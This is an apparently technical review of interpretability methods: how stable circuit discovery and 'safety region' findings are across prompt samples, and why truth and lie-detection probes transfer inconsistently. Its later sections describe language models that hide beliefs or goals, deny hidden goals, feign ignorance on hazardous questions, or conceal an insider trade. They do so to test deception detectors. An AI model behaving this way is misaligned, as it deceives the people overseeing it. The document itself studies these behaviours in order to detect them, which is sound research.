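Many automated searches for circuits have three steps. They score every edge (a connection between two components) on each prompt, average the scores over all prompts, and keep the edges with the largest averages. The score of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ is the change in some measure $M$ of the output, such as the logit difference, when the edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt:

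$$s_e(x) = M(x \text{ with } e \text{ patched}) - M(x), \qquad \hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_e(x_i)$$

An edge's average score depends on which prompts are sampled. If its scores have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across prompts, the average over $n$ independent prompts typically differs from the true average by about $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, so halving this sampling error takes four times as many prompts.

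Suppose the last step of the search keeps every edge whose average is above 1. This error can then change whether the search keeps an edge. The table shows how often the search would keep an edge with a new sample of prompts, assuming the averages follow a bell curve.

| True average of the edge | 100 prompts, standard deviation half the average | 1,000 prompts, standard deviation half the average | 100 prompts, standard deviation equal to the average |
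|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 34% | 10% | 42% |
| 1.02 | 65% | 89% | 58% |
| 1.10 | 97% | 100% | 82% |

Edges with true average scores of 0.98 and 1.02 matter almost equally, but if the threshold is 1, whether each one ends up in the circuit depends largely on which prompts were sampled. An included edge then counts as much as one with five times its score. The circuit changes more between samples when more edges lie near the threshold, and a network with tens of thousands of edges can have many.

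A difference in means has no threshold, so sampling error changes the direction only slightly. This may be why, for each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues got nearly the same direction from separate samples.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. They computed the effects exactly, by patching every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Because the effects were exact, this variation reflects the same edge mattering more for some prompts than for others, not approximation error.

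Researchers can still measure the average precisely despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of about 5 percent of the mean. But a circuit found from a handful of prompts may not describe what the network does on the others.

Exact patching is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually estimate its effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. When Méloux and colleagues used EAP on the same model, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which is at least as bad as the last column of the table.

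They then tested how much whole circuits vary, using EAP-IG, a refinement that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They measured overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU) or the Jaccard index, by dividing the number of edges that all the compared circuits share by the number that appear in any of them. The tasks were the "John and Mary" task, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

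They varied the prompts in three ways. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement (a standard technique known as the bootstrap), generated new datasets, and paraphrased the prompts. For the five combinations of task and model that they tested in all three ways, the average overlaps between pairs of circuits were:

| Task and model | Resampled | Newly generated | Paraphrased |
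|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| John and Mary, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| John and Mary, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual edges change with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the wording. But the first column is hard to reconcile with the second, because newly generated prompts should vary at least as much as prompts drawn from one existing dataset of the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits found with resampled prompts for the "John and Mary" task also gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits found with newly generated prompts. The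 experiments may therefore have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits, and the low overlaps in the first column may not come from sampling alone.

Some of the circuits were also tiny. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits for "John and Mary" had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the search settings. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of only 5/9, or 0.56. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the search returned the same single edge every time, so the overlap was 1.00. Méloux and colleagues include this score in their average of 0.56 for resampling. Without it, the average would be 0.50.

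Unstable circuits can still greatly narrow the search. When Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and the search settings together on the greater-than task, the 330 resulting circuits contained, between them, only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, about 1.4 percent. The most common edge appeared in 91.5 percent of the circuits, but only a handful appeared in more than 80 percent.

### Too few prompts, or prompts of different kinds

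Circuits found from two samples of prompts can differ because the samples are too small or because they contain different kinds of prompts. Using more prompts fixes only the first problem. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in image models, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rose steadily with the number of images, as we would expect if small samples caused the differences.

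Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied both causes in GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They also introduced a scoring method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), that reduces the differences between samples.

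CEAP and EAP-IG both move the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps. Write $a^k$ for an activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ for the gradient there. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step, so changes that don't affect the output add nothing to the score. For example, suppose an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second activation that rises by 1 in each of the three steps, with a constant gradient of 1/3, has a true effect of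 1 and scores 1 with both methods. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the second has the larger effect.

In the experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the models' behavior about equally well. The second result matters because a method that returned the same edges for every task would have perfect overlap. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to CEAP's more accurate ranking. That is plausible if EAP-IG's errors vary from prompt to prompt, but an error that was the same on every prompt would not make circuits less stable.

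In one study, researchers identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common.

In one case, researchers took the circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on the prompt "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect form. With the borrowed circuit, the incorrect form's probability was 0.22 higher. The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13.

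Two differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, which vary more. The templates also differ in grammar, not just wording. The verb has to agree with the first noun after "The teacher from the schools", but with the nearer noun after "The teachers that the school". A model could well compute these in different ways, even though linguists would call both subject–verb agreement.

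When a dataset mixes prompt templates on which edges score differently, the circuit depends on the proportions of the mix. Suppose an edge has an average score of 1 on one template and 0 on another, and the search keeps edges with averages above 0.4. If half the prompts use the first template, the edge averages 0.5 and the search keeps it, but if only 30 percent do, the edge averages 0.3 and the search drops it. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not change either result.

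Circuits found on different prompts can differ because of sampling noise or because the model handles different templates differently. To separate these causes, researchers can compare circuits from two random halves of one template's prompts, then circuits from two different templates, with the same number of prompts for each circuit. As the number of prompts grows, the overlap in edges within a template should approach 1, apart from edges almost exactly on the threshold for inclusion. The overlap between templates will level off lower if the model handles them differently.

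Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can take unlimited forms. But unlimited templates could still share a limited number of circuits, and in their clearest example many templates needed only two. They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, and researchers would have to find out which prompts belong to it.

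### Ten datasets and the search for a safety region

Several teams have claimed that certain weights are responsible for a model's safe behavior, mainly its refusal of harmful requests. If so, developers could freeze this "safety region" while they train the model for other purposes. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods find the same region from different sets of harmful prompts. They ran each method on ten datasets and computed the overlap shared by all ten regions. They then recomputed the overlap after removing the weights that the same method selected for ordinary requests.

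The first method comes in two versions, SNIP and Wanda. The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different thresholds.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | After removing weights for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights that most affect the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights that most affect the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
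| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights that rank high on harmful prompts consistently | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | The largest weights in a small add-on trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | A series of consecutive layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

The overlap of 0.01 comes from NLSR on Mistral-7B, and the other two models scored 0.39 and 0.45. NLSR looks for the region in the add-on rather than in the original weights. The add-on stores its change to each weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Two add-ons could therefore have identical effects but differ in their largest weights, so a low overlap is weaker evidence here than for the other methods.

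Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection of harmful prompts, and the tenth came from the method's original paper. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues removed the weights for ordinary requests, then added the datasets one at a time. Adding a dataset from the shared collection last lowered the overlap by 3.3 percent, while adding the original dataset last lowered it by 23.7 percent. Part of the instability therefore comes from the kind of prompt and would remain in larger samples.

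They also built datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings led to more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only five datasets, which make ten pairs. For SafeNeuron, with 12 types of harm, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

The overlap falls sharply after removing the weights for ordinary requests, so the most reproducible part of a "safety region" seems to consist largely of weights that the model needs for many kinds of text. Suppose the ten regions contain 100 different weights in total and 60 of these are in every region, for an overlap of 0.60. If 45 of the 60 also serve ordinary requests, removing them leaves 15 shared weights out of 55, and the overlap falls to 0.27. Wanda's results look much like this. If the removed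 weights had been spread evenly over shared and unshared weights, the overlap would have stayed at 0.60.

The first of SafeLayer's two stages held up. It compares activations for harmful and ordinary requests layer by layer, and in all ten datasets they began to separate at about the same middle layers. The second stage looks for the exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a range of layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried counting with keywords and with GPT-4 as a judge. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2. With three different sets of harmless requests, the refusals also peaked at different layers, including 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2. These results are consistent with safety involving the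 middle layers, but they don't establish which layer it ends at.

### Why 0.77 and 0.29 can describe equal stability

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. Its method makes models refuse harmful requests by retraining a small set of "safety neurons". To choose them, it trains a linear probe in each layer to tell harmful from benign prompts, and keeps the neurons with unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the neurons chosen with different random seeds (which set the randomness in the probe's training) overlapped by 77 percent on average. The neurons chosen with two different sets of harmful prompts overlapped by 90 percent on average.

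Oddly, changing the prompts made less difference than changing only the seed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap was 84 percent between datasets and 63 percent between seeds. This is probably because the comparison between datasets used the same seed for both. If many different probes can separate the prompts, the seed influences which one training produces, so sharing a seed makes the results more alike. Both datasets were also paired with the same benign prompts. The 90 percent is therefore probably higher than two independent teams would get. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds mainly to neurons near the threshold.

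These percentages look far better than the 0.29 that Li and colleagues report for SNIP on Llama-2-7B at its strictest threshold. But the comparison between NeST's datasets involves two sets of neurons, while the 0.29 is the overlap of ten sets. Suppose there are 100 core components, and each run of a method selects each of them with probability 0.9 and selects nothing else. Two runs share 81 components on average, and 99 appear in at least one run, so the overlap is about 0.82. In ten runs, only about 35 components appear every time, while practically all 100 appear at least once, so the overlap is about 0.35. For $k$ runs and selection probability $p$, the overlap is approximately

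$$J_k = \frac{p^k}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

| Probability of selecting each core component | Overlap of two runs | Overlap of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

If NeST's 77 percent figure for seeds also compares runs in pairs, this formula would put it at about 0.25 for ten runs. Overlaps of 0.28 to 0.72 for ten regions would correspond to about 0.79 to 0.94 for two. So the regions that Li and colleagues describe as having low to moderate overlap could be more stable than NeST's neurons.

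The conversion is only rough, because real components don't all have the same chance of selection. If each run selects the same 80 components plus 20 new ones, two runs share 80 of the 120 components selected in total, an overlap of 0.67. Ten runs share 80 of 280, an overlap of 0.29. With equal probabilities, an overlap of 0.29 for ten runs would have meant 0.79 for two. Adding runs can only lower the overlap, so a figure for ten datasets has to be judged by a different standard from a figure for two.

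Random selections also overlap by chance, and they overlap more when each run selects more weights. If two runs each pick 1 percent of the weights at random, they share 0.01 percent of all weights, and 1.99 percent appear in at least one selection, so their overlap is about 0.005. For two random selections of 20 percent, it is 0.11. For ten random selections, it is practically zero at either size. Even the overlap of 0.01 for NLSR, which selects 20 percent, is therefore tens of thousands of times the chance level. The circuits for the two prompts about senators and teachers overlap by 0.13, roughly 11 times the 0.011 expected for random circuits of their sizes, although one circuit failed badly on the other's prompt.

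Circuits can overlap more than chance predicts because some components are active on any prompt, so the overlap between circuits for different tasks is a better baseline. Wu and colleagues used this baseline in small code-writing models in which most weights are zero. In models with fewer nonzero weights, circuits for different templates of one task overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount. The models may therefore have been reusing the same few components for everything rather than merging the circuits for one task. Li and colleagues guarded against mistaking such shared components for task-specific ones by removing the weights used for ordinary requests.

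Circuits can also be only modestly more stable than random ones. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits from GPT-2 small scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, while random circuits of the same size scored 0.42.

### A stable core with changing edges

Overlap treats all edges as equally important, so losing a circuit's main edge lowers it no more than losing a trivial one. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes a circuit search repeated with 25 settings. Only 2.5 percent of the edges appeared every time, while 73 percent appeared less than half the time. The edges that always appeared had on average about 70 times as much estimated influence as those that appeared once. This fits a stable core surrounded by edges near the threshold for inclusion. However, the correlation between how often an edge appeared and how much ablating it mattered was only 0.29, so stability is a poor guide to the importance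 of any single edge. Only the search settings varied, so a new sample of prompts could still change the core.

Different edges can also lead to nearly the same intervention. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of sparse autoencoder features. On Gemma-2-2B, two samples of prompts gave circuits with edge overlaps of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The steering vectors from the two samples were more alike, with average cosines of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.97 for sycophancy. Each vector is an average over many features, so swapping a few edges hardly changes it. The sycophancy result would therefore look unstable if a paper published the edges and very stable if it published the vector. The effects of steering were also similar between samples, which is worth checking because high cosines between averaged vectors can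 be misleading. Steering reduced toxicity by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.011 between samples, and sycophancy by 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

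## Truth and deception: why probes transfer in some studies and fail in others

Studies of truth and deception mostly test whether probes transfer, meaning that researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on text of another kind. This is a harder test than checking whether a direction stays the same when researchers resample their prompts. Some teams found probes that transfer well and concluded that language models have a general truth direction. Others found probes that did no better than guessing on new text, or ranked false statements above true ones, and concluded that models represent truth differently in each task.

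### Training and testing a probe

A researcher collects statements labeled true or false, runs the model on each, and saves an activation $h$ from one layer, usually at the last token. The simplest probes are linear and compute a score $\theta \cdot h$. Training adjusts the vector $\theta$, called the probe's direction, so that true statements score higher than false ones.

Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (or a random lie above a random honest answer). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

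Four classes of probe are common:

- Difference in means works as in the refusal studies, with true and false statements as the two groups.
- Logistic regression chooses $\theta$ and a constant $b$ to minimize $-\sum_i [y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)]$. Here $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and $p_i$ is the score $\theta \cdot h_i + b$ converted to a probability. It can exploit any feature that separates the training examples, even one that barely varies.
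- Unsupervised contrast methods need no labels. The best known, contrast-consistent search (Burns and colleagues, 2023), takes pairs such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". It minimizes $(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$, so that the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. Any property that holds for exactly one answer in each pair satisfies this, whether or not the property is truth.
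- Small neural networks can combine features in non-linear ways, so they can detect a property that no single direction represents.

Two teams could therefore disagree because they used different classes of probe, but probes of different classes often fail to transfer to the same data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained linear probes on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using a small Llama 2 chat model. Logistic regression was right 82 percent of the time on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54 percent on eight other datasets. Difference in means fell from 77 to 51 percent. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave the right result 63 percent of the time, both on TruthfulQA and on the other datasets.

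### Control tasks and the Othello board

A probe can score well by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe could predict these labels well only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

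They applied this to parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. Probes were slightly more accurate on its first layer than on its second, but much more selective on the second. Researchers would therefore have located parts of speech in the first layer if they reported accuracy and in the second if they reported selectivity.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different control in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four classes of probe to tell true statements about animals from false ones. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four classes on the real model, so the probes on the real model were detecting something it had learned. But a trained model also learns which statements are common or likely, and neither random weights nor a control task can show that a probe detects truth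 rather than how common or likely a statement is.

Probe results can also depend on how researchers define the property. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly but small neural networks did well, so the transformer seemed to represent the board non-linearly. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

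Suppose an activation has an entry $m$ that is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another entry, $c$, is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when the product $mc$ is 1. No weighted sum of $m$ and $c$ has the same sign as their product in all four cases, so a linear probe for color fails. A small neural network can compute the product itself, and its success says little about whether the model does so. (With no limits on such mappings, researchers can claim too many representations, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.)

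### Why probes fail on negated sentences

Negation causes a similar problem for truth probes. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks that recognized true statements on topics absent from their training data, and Marks and Tegmark reported a linear truth direction that transferred across topics and sentence structures. But when Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes failed.

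Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, explained this failure with two directions. Write $\tau = 1$ for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p = 1$ for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. On their account, an activation is approximately

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the statement with "not" taken out. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but its $\tau p$ is −1, because Paris and Australia don't belong together.

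Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, they differ along $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, a difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements separates true from false negated ones by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

The probe works if $t_G$ is longer, guesses if the two have equal lengths, and reverses the ranking if $t_P$ is longer.

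The lengths change with depth, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they recovered in the middle layers. The variance along the two directions matches the formula:

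| Layer | Share of truth-related variance along $t_G$ | Share along $t_P$ | What the formula predicts for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.10 | About 0.38 | Reversed ranking |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 | Close to guessing |
| Middle layers | Larger than along $t_P$ | Shrinking | Correct ranking |

Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition between layers rather than a universal property. This limit on the claim is fair, though the same formula also accounts for the layers before and after the transition.

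Bao and colleagues proposed that failures on negation come from the model, not the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The four classes of probe gave nearly the same results except in the weakest models.

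However, this experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the layer. Bao and colleagues read each model only at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Llama-2-7B had a clear best layer for only one topic. Probes at a later layer might have worked on more topics in both models. The threshold for success was also low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

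### Orthogonal directions or a shared one

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. The seven datasets covered trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between some trivia datasets but did badly on most other pairs. Most pairs of probe directions had cosine similarities below 0.5, which the researchers describe as near-orthogonal. They conclude that truth directions depend on the task.

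In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after training probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four, but transfer failed for sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and for what they call expectation-inverted lies. However, a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset.

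The most striking failure was a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies, which had an AUROC of 0.28 when tested on the five kinds of truth. In the expectation-inverted data, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, and Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. A probe that partly tracks factual truth will therefore learn it with the opposite sign. Reversing the probe's scores gives an AUROC of 0.72, so it transferred fairly well except for the sign.

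A probe can fail to transfer even when a shared truth direction exists. At layer 7 of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied, a probe trained on affirmative statements labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Yet Bürger and colleagues' formula includes a general truth direction, $t_G$, that separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The probe misses $t_G$ because a second direction, $t_P$, which reverses under negation, works even better on the training data. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

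On the other hand, successful joint training doesn't show that the model has one common representation of truth. Suppose true and false statements have activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one dataset, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. The datasets have nothing in common, and a probe trained on one gives every statement in the other a score of zero. Yet the direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be sums of more specific ones. They also found directions that worked in one domain and were close to guessing in the others, after they had removed the general ones. (Whether the model uses any of these directions is a separate matter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the direction that reads a concept best is not the one that steers it best.)

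A better test is to train a probe on several domains and test it on one that was left out. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six of their datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and got about 70 percent accuracy on kinds of task absent from training, 14 points better than a probe trained on a single dataset. About ten examples per dataset were enough, so variety mattered more than quantity. The two results are consistent with a partly shared direction that researchers can find only with varied training data and that still misses much of what is specific to a new task. Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models in which Bao and colleagues found no transfer to negated statements, so even a weak model can have a partly shared direction that training on a single dataset doesn't find.

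### What a cosine of 0.5 means for two probes

The word "near-orthogonal" makes the conflict look larger than it is. In the model that Azizian and colleagues mainly analyzed, a cosine of 0.5 is about 30 standard deviations above the average for random vectors. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared directions from a setting where the prompt instructed the model to deceive and one where it only gave the model a reason to. The cosines were 0.52 for lies by fabrication and 0.44 for lies by omission. Luikham took them as evidence of a shared component, while another paper treated about the same cosine as evidence of separation.

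Random vectors are a weak baseline for real activations, but the ordinary cosine has another flaw as a measure of how alike two probes are. It gives every entry equal weight, although some entries hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weighted it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

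Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6, so they seem to point in roughly opposite directions. But their weighted cosine is 0.999, because the second entry varies too little to affect the scores much.

The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variance in transfer between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is almost perfect on its own dataset, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well there. The result is still a good reason not to infer separate representations from a low ordinary cosine.

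Azizian and colleagues offer two further arguments for separate directions, but neither is strong. First, they trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activation, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries. But when several entries carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different entries and still detect the same information. Second, they found that adding the separate probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets, and argued that overlapping directions would have interfered. But the sum of similar vectors points in roughly the same direction as each of them, so a shared direction could also explain this result.

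### Lies, mistakes and role-play

Studies of deception add another source of conflict, because researchers disagree about what the probe should detect:

| What the model does | False statement? | Contradicts the model's usual answer? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
| Drops a correct answer when an expert user suggests a wrong one | Yes | Yes | Not clearly |
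| Denies having a hidden goal that it has | Yes | Depends on how researchers ask | Yes |
| Hides an insider trade by mentioning only its other, true reasons | No | No | Yes |

A probe for false statements would flag the first four rows, while a probe for strategic deception should flag only the last two. Researchers who test either probe on the other's examples will find poor transfer, even if both probes work perfectly.

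Role-play shows how much a probe's ability to transfer depends on its training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions both as the usual assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astrologer or a medieval physician. They count a character's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the assistant would normally say. They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, which differed mainly in their training data. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers were both given under the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed whether an answer was true.

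To find out what the probes detected, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. In another, the false answer was the more likely text, and in the third, it matched a character's private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction, passed all three. Since the new probe was also linear, the improvement came from the training data.

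Results on sycophancy are harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues tested probes for factual truth on sycophantic lies in Llama-70B and found an AUROC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. They suggest that chat training makes the model represent sycophancy less like other kinds of untruth. But in their data, the user claims expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, before suggesting an answer. A model that switches to that answer may have treated the suggestion as evidence and changed its view. Its new answer would then be a mistake rather than a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it.

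Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four models, includes a set in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all the lies in this set deny knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any probe. To remove wording as a clue, they then compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." In Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Directions computed from deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions on these replies. A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer did separate the lies from the honest replies, clearly in two of the four models and narrowly in a third.

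Performance on this set depended heavily on the probe's layer. The benchmark's own probe, at layer 20 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.12, while a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well. Poulis and colleagues found reversed rankings on negated statements at about the same relative depth as layer 20. Most of the lies in this set contain "not", so the cause may be the same, though nobody seems to have tested this. Even the middle-layer probe caught none of the lies at the benchmark's strict threshold, so a paper that counted detected lies would have reported complete failure.

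### One deception detector or several

Instructed and spontaneous lies have enough in common for probes trained on one to transfer to the other to some extent. Luikham's probes for spontaneous lies were right 98 percent of the time on instructed ones, while the best transfer in the other direction reached 89 percent. Accuracy depended more on which token was probed than on the direction of transfer. At the last token of the prompt, before any reply, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies was right only 53 percent of the time.

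Changing the language may affect a probe's transfer less than changing the kind of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on prompted lies and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. One detector was a linear probe for strategic deception from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who had reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies.

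On the models trained to hide something, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but few lies crossed the threshold. The balanced accuracy of a second probe, which reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

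Some probe failures in earlier studies may come from statements wrongly labeled as lies. A model lies about a hidden belief only if it holds that belief, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most earlier models meant to have hidden beliefs actually held them. One model, which researchers had trained to treat the user as female, still assumed the user was a man in 23 percent of new situations.

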